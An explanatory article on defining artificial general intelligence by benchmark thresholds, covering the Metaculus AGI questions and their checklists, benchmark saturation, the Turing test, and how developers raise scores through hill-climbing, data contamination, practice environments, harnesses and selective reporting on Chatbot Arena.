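# Defining artificial general intelligence by benchmark scores: the Metaculus questions, hill-climbing and real-world usefulness

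## What does it mean to define AGI by a test score?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers took up the term around the turn of the century, when some of them felt that AI had narrowed to building systems that excel at single tasks such as chess. Researchers never agreed on exactly what the term covers. One popular way around the disagreement is to define AGI as any system that reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. Such a definition lets people bet on AGI, award prizes for it and check claims that it has arrived, and it gives developers a number to raise.

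### Benchmarks, thresholds and saturation

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers share to compare systems. The word comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove used as a fixed reference for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to computer buyers of the 1960s, who ran standard programs on rival machines before choosing one. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, backed by the US defence research agency DARPA, adopted a similar scheme in which everyone trained on the same public data and a referee scored the entries. Researchers who had seen new results about twice a year could now score an experiment every hour. These early tests closely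 resembled the work the systems were meant to do. A benchmark for "language understanding", let alone general intelligence, uses a small sample of tasks to represent a much wider range of abilities.

A threshold definition adds a pass mark. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes out what such a definition has to specify. Let Π(τ, A; B) be the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that system A earns on task τ within a budget B of computing power, time and outside tools. The system succeeds at the task if

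Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ

where θ is the pass mark. A claim about *general* ability also needs a collection of tasks, a weight for each, and a rule for combining the results. One rule takes the weighted average; a stricter one demands a pass on all but a small share of the tasks.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how its scores are combined. Suppose a system earns full marks on nine of ten equally weighted tasks and zero on the other. Its average is 0.9, so it meets a 90% threshold, but it fails any rule that requires a pass on every task. If the failed task counted for 15% of the total, the average would drop to 0.85 and the system would no longer meet the threshold either. Majumdar proves more generally that a slight change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, although with an average score this can happen only to a system that barely passed. Majumdar also reaches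 a broader conclusion that is harder to dispute, which is that a claim of AGI that leaves out the tasks, the scoring and the budget is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the first-ranked and fifth-ranked systems' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. For example, if the best system scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 90%, their formula puts the uncertainty at about nine percentage points. R is then about 0.22 and the index about 0.95, which they class as very high saturation.

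Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks, and 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends on how the formula discounts large tests. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20. Without this discount, the index in the example would be about 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

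Saturation is different from passing a threshold. Leading systems can have similar scores that are all far below mastery, and a system can match people on a benchmark that still separates it from its rivals. Saturation is also not always a fault. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark measured the task well, its saturation may simply mean that developers have solved the task.

### Why a test takes the place of the concept

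A forecasting site cannot score predictions about "intelligence" until someone writes rules for what counts as a yes, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Panel surveys need them too. The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* listed required abilities and capped running costs at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Regulators have similar needs, and Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

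The best-known substitution of a test for a concept dates from 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He declined to begin with definitions because, if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of the words, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

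Turing's game lacked most of the features of a modern benchmark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he set no list of questions, length of play or number of rounds. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Later readers often quote this figure as a pass mark, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the prediction from the test.

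People could investigate Turing's new question, but he could not guarantee that it had the same answer as the one it replaced. He acknowledged that opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate. The problem appeared in practice with the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game, with a minor award for the year's best entry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observers widely agreed that entrants designed their programs solely to win that award, with no thought that their methods might lead to a machine able to pass the full test. Those programs failed under fairly simple questioning.

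### Five families of definition

The tests that people have proposed for AGI fall into five families, according to what earns the points.

An exam scores a machine on its answers to hard questions. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a two-hour exam in which a machine competes against three graduate students. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces its rules. A checklist requires one system to pass several separate tests, as in a later Metaculus question about the first "general" AI. An imitation test, modelled on Turing's game, scores a system on whether it can pass as a person.

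Other definitions consider more than how well a system performs on a given test. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns skills on unfamiliar tasks, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. Economic definitions are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) criticises this wording for assuming that other kinds of work are worth less.

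Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the kind of definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against competing definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under one based on learning efficiency or one modelled on the psychological testing of people. Under the economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and newer systems might well change particular results. But better systems would not remove the cause of the disagreement, which is that the definitions measure different things. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about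 whether it is AGI.

### Evidence, sufficiency and meaning

Someone who reports a high score may be making any of three claims, and people arguing about AGI often switch between them. The weakest is that the score is some *evidence* of general intelligence. A stronger claim is that the score is *sufficient*, so any system that reaches it has general intelligence, whatever else is true of the system. The strongest is that reaching the score is what "AGI" *means*, so once a system has done so, there is no further question about whether it is AGI.

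A test score is evidence that can be strong or weak, and later findings can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Turing's test this way, so that success in many long games against skilled interrogators supports a claim of intelligence far better than success in one short game against novices. How much an exam mark shows depends largely on which other abilities usually accompany it. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring reported that when a large group of people takes one intelligence test and then another, the differences between individuals come out approximately the same. A person's mark therefore gives some indication of how they would do on tasks that were not on the test. Nobody can assume the same of a machine, and Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score may be unable to do what a person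 with that score could do.

The philosopher Ned Block devised a thought experiment that challenges the claim that passing a test is sufficient for intelligence. He imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that behaves exactly like a person because it looks up every response in a table prepared in advance. If Blockhead is possible and has no intelligence, then no behavioural test is strictly sufficient. One answer is that the table could never exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that a table covering just 50 exchanges of conversation would need about 10^22,278 entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. This is a good defence of open-ended conversation as a test, but not of a published exam, because an answer key to a thousand questions fits in a very small file. How close a test comes to being sufficient therefore depends heavily on whether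 anyone could have prepared the answers beforehand.

Plenty of current disagreement is about whether evidence of intelligence is enough to establish it. In 2026 four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that the machine Turing envisaged has arrived, as Johnson reported for the university. A critic can accept all the behaviour they describe and still reject their conclusion, by holding that the behaviour supports a claim of intelligence without establishing it.

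Boring also gave the claim about meaning its classic slogan, that intelligence is what the tests test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it as a warning about circularity, because a measure that researchers can check only against other intelligence tests is never tied to anything outside those tests. Turing refused to equate thinking with success in his imitation game. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him telling a BBC audience in 1952 that, if pressed for a definition, he could say little more than that thinking was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He also allowed that an intelligent machine might play the game badly.

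A forecaster may still have good reason to stipulate a meaning. "For this question, AGI means a system that passes the following tests" is a usable rule, and it does no harm as long as readers remember that it applies only to that question. It does harm when people repeat a forecast about the tests as a forecast about AGI. It is then hard even to state the most important objection, that the tests may not measure general intelligence. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" abilities fall short on construct validity because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who assembled it. Anyone who holds that the score *is* the ability cannot raise this objection, because by that definition the test cannot mismeasure the ability.

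### Hill-climbing

Construct validity matters even more because developers work to raise their scores. One way they do this is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system and keeping whatever raises a chosen score, much as a walker in fog might find a summit by always stepping uphill. Suppose a developer has a system that correctly answers 120 of the 200 questions on an exam. She tries ten changes, one at a time, and keeps only the three that raise the score, which brings it to 130. She then repeats the process with ten more changes, and continues until the system reaches 180.

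Suppose the three changes she kept were adding many worked mathematics problems to the training data, instructing the system to check each answer, and getting it to phrase answers in the way the exam's marking program accepts. The mathematics may help the system with problems very unlike those on the exam. Checking may help too, though it slows the answers. The phrasing is useless outside this exam. Her procedure doesn't distinguish between the three changes, because it records only whether the score went up.

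Developers have strong incentives to hill-climb on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI. But hill-climbing is also how engineers improve almost anything they can measure, and a developer who climbs a well-chosen benchmark may end up with a system that does the real job better. Under a threshold definition, a system that reaches the required score counts as AGI whether or not it does the real job better. Anyone who hopes to use the system, or to forecast its effects on the world, therefore needs to know when a higher score means a more useful system.

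## What do the Metaculus questions require, and have they been met?

Metaculus hosts three well-known questions about when machines will reach human-level intelligence, and well over a thousand people have made predictions on each. One is about a two-hour exam, and the other two use checklists to define "weakly general" and "general" AI. Metaculus has not resolved any of them, although leading models have clearly reached some of the scores on the checklists.

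### An exam that nobody has held

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus and posts there as Anthony, wrote the parity question, which opened in December 2016. It describes an exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions, over two hours, to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. A marker with no stake in the result scores the answers without knowing whose they are. The question resolves as a yes if a machine outscores at least two of the three students before 2040.

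The interviewers should choose questions that favour the students. This makes the exam much harder to prepare for than a published benchmark, because interviewers can choose whatever current models do badly. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person, and the students may not consult the machine they are competing against. Aguirre's rules did not mention other AI systems, which was reasonable in 2016. Someone later copied the exam to Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, and had to add a ban on other AI systems. Under the new rules, the exam's administrator must also try to hide the AI-written answers that now appear above search results.

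A two-hour exam leaves out much of what people do with their intelligence, including physical work, projects that last for days, and learning a job from colleagues. The cost of running the machine also doesn't affect the result.

Nobody has held the exam, probably for practical reasons. Aguirre named no organiser and no budget, and someone would have to recruit the interviewers, the students and the marker to get a single result. A developer can run an existing benchmark far more cheaply and repeat it on the next model. Forecasters also don't need a result soon, since Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for January 2040.

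In November 2025 the forecast stood at 96%, with about 2,800 forecasters. In October 2024 the median forecast was 97.5% but the mean was only 83.2%, so a minority must have been far more doubtful than the rest. They may have doubted that a machine could pass the exam, or that anyone would ever hold it. In the Manifold version, if nobody holds an exam in time, the market's author will settle it at their own estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. Traders there are therefore forecasting one person's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

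### The checklist for "weakly general" AI

In January 2020 Aguirre tried a different approach. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters for a date and replaced the exam with a list of existing tests. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the conditions:

- The system can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, the annual chatbot contest.
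- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about pronouns. In "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", the word "it" means the jug. Change "tall" to "small" and it means the cupboard.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
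- It learns to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, from the picture on the screen and the standard controls. It has to explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A single system has to meet all four conditions. To rule out a bundle of separate programs, Aguirre required the system to be unified enough to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while playing the game. He described the list as easy for a typical college-educated person, but that overstates how easy it is, since about three-quarters of students fall short of the SAT mark.

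The rules for settling the question are looser than its conditions, because a developer can settle it by stating confidently and credibly that its system would qualify, without a demonstration. If people dispute the claim, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgement comes much later. An existing system could therefore qualify while the question is still open.

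### The checklist for "general" AI

The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a harder list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces it. Barnett kept the requirement for one unified system and set four new conditions:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to try to expose the machine.
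- Given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or does something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with the first program it submits for each.

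The MMLU condition sets both a minimum average and a minimum for each subject, so a system that averages 93% still fails if it gets 74% in one subject. The rule that only first attempts count matters even more. A model that solves a problem on 60% of its attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵) if it could make five independent attempts and submit the best, but under Barnett's condition its success rate is 60%.

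A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote that the whole list has been met.

Barnett came to think this list was out of date. In July 2022 he opened what he considered a clearer and more thorough replacement, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It drops the car, the multiple-choice exam and the programming, leaving only conversation. The test must last at least two hours. The judges and the people competing against the AI must be experts on how current AI systems fail, and all of them should be trying to make it lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, a judge counts in the AI's favour if they rate it as more human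 than at least one of them.

The replacement never displaced the original. In October 2025 it had 175 forecasters, while the list that Barnett had disowned had about 1,800.

### How a leading model measures up

The table below takes GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2026, and assumes that it can do whatever earlier leading models did.

| Condition | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Parity exam** | Never tested | Nobody has convened the exam |
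| **Weakly general AI** | | |
| Silver-medal Turing test | Disputed | An earlier model passed five-minute tests, but the contest no longer exists |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | Met | Commentators credit models from several years ago |
| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | Disputed | Models reach the score, but nobody has shown that they meet the limit on training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Disputed | The person who ran the model doubted the fine print |
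| All four in one unified system | Never tested | No single demonstration covers the list |
| **General AI** | | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Never tested | Published successes come from much shorter tests |
| Model car | Never tested | No recognised demonstration |
| MMLU, 90% average and 75% minimum | Met | Metaculus resolved a separate question on MMLU in 2025 |
| APPS, 90% at first attempt | Never tested | No recognised result under Barnett's rule |

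The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick has been more generous. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 he counted three of the four conditions for weakly general AI as met, with only the Atari game left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Aguirre asked for a single model that meets all the conditions, but this is probably a small problem, since a newer model can usually do what its predecessors did. There are larger problems with counting the Turing test and the SAT as met.

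*The Turing test.* The 2023 essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs what the silver medal involved. In the final, each of four judges spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person, and a program had to fool half of the judges. If a program imitated a person so well that each judge could only guess, it would fool at least two of the four with a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. Failing nearly a third of the time is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's demand for a system that passes "reliably".

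The best evidence that a model has passed comes from an experiment that a trader cited on Manifold's *AGI When?*, in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time. If the model did as well with the Loebner judges, it would fool at least two of the four about 94% of the time. But the conversations in the experiment lasted only five minutes, and the 2023 essay gives good reasons to expect a lower rate in a longer contest. An expert judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A program can also give itself away by knowing things most people don't, such as the population of Norway. A judge can also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something that its developer has trained it to refuse.

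Nobody can settle this by entering a model for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, because the prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. When Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed, forecasters put the chance at 60%. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether language models have passed the Turing test. Those who think the models have passed also disagree about whether passing is a sign of intelligence.

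A leading model can be far above the required SAT score and still fail Aguirre's condition, because he allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. He presumably wanted to test mathematical ability rather than familiarity with the exam. But developers train on huge collections of text and have no commercial reason to remove old SAT exams from them. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data, so they can't confirm that a model complies. Perhaps no leading model will ever strictly meet the condition, however good it is at mathematics.

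The MMLU condition has been much easier to judge, because anyone can run a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and the answer key leaves little room for dispute. Metaculus resolved a separate question on it, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020), with a date of 20 June 2025.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has become the most discussed obstacle. The player explores an underground pyramid full of ladders, keys and traps, and has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback.

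Aguirre's interest in the game goes back to a 2017 question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017). The last forecast before the question closed was June 2019. OpenAI came close in 2018. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* reported that its best program found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally found them all. But this was a specialised game-playing program that couldn't take the SAT or hold a conversation, so it was the kind of component that Aguirre's rule about a unified system excludes.

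*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an early attempt with a general-purpose system, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. The author tested it on a much simpler platform game written for the purpose. Operator worked out what most of the objects did but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving upwards. It reached the top only after the author told it to keep pressing the button, and then solved the last puzzle without an explanation. The author concluded that Operator now met the condition as originally intended. That conclusion is too generous, because the author had removed much of the visual difficulty, helped with the rest, and admitted that the real game required far better vision and control than Operator had.

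In September 2026 a player ran GPT-6 Astra on Montezuma's Revenge, but doubted that the run met the question's detailed conditions. Aguirre's wording makes any such run difficult to judge. The system has to use "just visual inputs", which excludes a harness (the software around a model during a test) that describes the screen in words or reads the character's position from the game's memory. It also has to "learn" the game, but a language model has very likely been trained on walkthroughs of it. The 100-hour limit is hard to apply if the game pauses while the model generates its next move. A panel could reasonably decide each of these points either way. Aguirre wrote the rules before any chatbot could play the game.

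### How the forecasts have moved

Until 2023, forecasts of when weakly general AI would arrive moved sharply earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* records a median of about 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had taken part. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for both checklists in October 2022. The later figures come from copies of the Metaculus pages.

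| Time of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
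| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The latest median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI is 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The latest median for general AI is 15 April 2030.

Oddly, the forecast date for weakly general AI in the table moved later through 2025 and the first half of 2026, while AI was improving quickly. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected it in 2026. Their median forecast was April 2027 by September 2025 and June 2028 by June 2026.

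Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen within four years and thinks it equally likely at any time in that period, so her median is two years from now. If a year passes and nothing happens, the remaining probability is spread over three years, and her median moves six months later even though she has learned nothing else. But the actual median moved by six months between September and the end of October 2025, which is much too fast for this effect alone. Many forecasters must have changed their minds, perhaps because they had looked at the conditions again.

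### Letter or spirit

These forecasts are useful only to readers who know whether the forecasters were predicting when the written conditions would be met or when something they would call AGI would arrive. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the weakly general question "seems resolved in spirit" since GPT-3 and other systems of 2020. On that view, the median forecast only estimates when the written conditions will be formally met.

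Some forecasters do read the conditions. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified system requirement. The forecasts for different questions also suggest attention to the wording. In October 2025 the median for Barnett's long Turing test was May 2029, and forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass another demanding Turing test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The median for general AI was June 2033. Since AI had already met the MMLU requirement, the extra four years presumably reflect the model car and, to a lesser extent, the programming problems. The comparison is rough because different people answered the different questions, but someone who ignored the wording would have little reason to put general AI so much later.

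Other people don't remember the conditions. The Operator essay includes a two-hour Turing test among the requirements for weakly general AI, but that test comes from Barnett's list. Blockchain.News misreports the 75th percentile on the SAT as a score of 75%. If people who write about the checklist make such mistakes, some of the 1,800 who forecast on it probably do too. The median most likely mixes both kinds of prediction, in proportions that nobody has measured.

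A system can fail a question's criteria while far exceeding the general ability they are meant to test, or meet them without having that ability. An AI could do every desk job in the economy and still fail Barnett's checklist because it lacked a robot that could build the model car. A developer could also train a system on pronoun puzzles, school mathematics, one Atari game and imitating a person in conversation. That system might meet every condition for weakly general AI and be of little use for anything else.

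Metaculus may never clearly settle whether the conditions have been met. By mid-2026 it had called the Loebner question ambiguous and annulled another long-running question, on when an AI program would be better than humans at forecasting. Aguirre and two experts could end up deciding the question on weakly general AI by voting on what it means to "learn" a game. A developer could make their decision easier by building a system that meets each condition exactly as written, but it has little reason to. Few customers want a chatbot that hides what it knows to pass for human, and developers focus on benchmarks that their rivals and customers follow.

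## How do developers raise a benchmark score, step by step?

A hill-climbing developer usually starts by picking a published test that its customers and rivals already follow. To raise the model's score, it can change the model's training, the software around the model, or the computing power it spends on each question. Finally, it decides which version to release and which results to publish. Some of these changes also make the model better at other work, while others raise only the score.

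### Why developers want high scores

Benchmark results have shifted large amounts of AI funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 the best AI could not beat simple statistical methods on a DARPA speech benchmark, and that this result helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network's results on ImageNet, a test of image classification, set off the boom in deep learning. Companies now launch models with tables comparing their scores with those of rivals.

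Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that top scores bring reputational and financial rewards, but they see no good scientific or engineering reason to chase them. Some tests also carry prizes. The ARC Prize Foundation set a target score of 85% for its grand prize on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary.

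Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in November 2025 that only self-discipline keeps a team from tailoring its model to public tests, and that the pressure to do so is high because everyone else does. He knows the industry well, but he named no company and gave no figures.

### Leaked questions

A score can rise simply because the model was trained on the answers, which is the simplest way for it to happen. The web text that developers train on includes benchmark questions, solutions and discussions of both. Researchers call this contamination, and *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes how it has made scores on common benchmarks harder to interpret.

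Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on an exam, and a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data. If it has memorized every leaked answer, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. The extra eight points won't carry over to any other exam, unless the leaked text included worked solutions from which the model learned a method.

Contamination can be accidental. A developer can search its training data for exact copies of the questions and still miss a translation or a paraphrase. Without access to the data, outsiders can't tell whether contamination was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it raised a score. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, calls the apparent gains an "unknown mixture" of real improvement, hidden contamination and the pursuit of benchmark scores.

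Keeping the questions private helps, but if a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer still receives every question the model is asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Although visitors write new prompts every day, which should make the test hard to learn, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that the researchers had access to came up again word for word in January 2025.

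### Practice tasks that resemble the test

A developer can also train a model on new tasks like those on the test, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Each task needs a setting, such as a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website, which the industry calls an environment.

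Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Most of those who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task it trains on. At those prices, a developer could buy 1,000 practice tasks and train on them for $2.6 million to $4.4 million, not counting environments such as the copied websites. A large laboratory can afford that for a benchmark it cares about. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over one year.

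Some of these tasks closely resemble benchmarks. In one common type, the model must repair software until its tests pass, which is also the format of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect, a company that pays outsiders to build environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. But the resemblance doesn't prove that a laboratory bought a task to raise its score, since customers also pay for software repair. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing quickly for tasks that involve office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One supplier told them that laboratories focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

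The evidence about developers' motives comes mainly from well-placed people speaking in general terms. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, OpenAI's former chief scientist said researchers "take inspiration from the evals" (the tests) when deciding what to train on. He thought they did so inadvertently, because they wanted good results on release day, and part of his account of other companies was hearsay. Karpathy was blunter in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that teams "inevitably" build practice environments close to the benchmarks, and called training on the test set "a new art form". Neither identified a particular model whose developer had done this.

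Such practice may not help much with other work. Sutskever compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought that current models resembled the first. The analogy is plausible but not based on measurement. Barber and Denain report slightly more direct testimony from a supplier, who said that practice in mathematics carries over to other abilities less well than other kinds of practice do.

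Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Another AI model judged each version's answers against those of a rival model. For comparison, they also tested the versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in Barnett's checklist.

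| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. That goes a little too far, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and practice at answering people's prompts was unlikely to add much knowledge. The versions with more Arena data may well have become better at other conversations, which the experiment didn't test. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish what would happen to scores on the Arena itself, where people vote. The result is still a convincing example of what happens on a fixed test.

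### Prompts, harnesses and computing power

A developer can raise a score without retraining the model by changing the harness, which determines what instructions the model gets, which tools it can use, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and what happens when it runs out of time. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites research on a coding harness called SWE-agent that raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points.

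Customers benefit from a better harness if the developer gives it to them. A tool that lets the model search a large body of code will help a programmer as much as it helped on the benchmark, but an instruction to write answers in the form the benchmark's grader expects won't.

The developer can also let the model work for longer, or have it answer each question several times and submit the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right on 60% of its attempts. A majority vote over five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. But if the model gets a question right on only 40% of its attempts, a vote over 25 is right only 15% of the time. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be submitted, so it raises the total score only if that answer is correct on enough of the questions.

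Gains from extra computing power often carry over to other tasks, but only for people who will pay for that power. A company choosing a model for millions of routine requests won't spend as much on each one as OpenAI spent per puzzle to get its high score on ARC-AGI, so the model's score at an ordinary setting is a much better guide for that company.

### Picking the best of 27 versions

By the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests them all and publishes only the best result, the published score will tend to be too high even if nobody has cheated.

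Suppose 27 versions are in fact equally good. Each one's measured score is its true level plus a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. The top score probably belongs to a version that was lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected top score is

true level + 2.0 × standard error

The multiplier is 0.56 for the better of two versions, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of fifty, so most of the advantage comes from the first few versions.

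Singh and colleagues found that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena. They analysed about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The site let developers test unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish the results. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

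To test how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap is only noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise when it publishes the luckier score. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is between 10 and 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead means winning about 53% of contests against the lower-ranked model. This is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

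LMArena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because more votes reduce the standard error. Dividing 11 by the multiplier of 2.25 gives a standard error of about five points. With only 1,000 votes, it would be about 8.5 points, and the best of 27 would score about 17 points too high.

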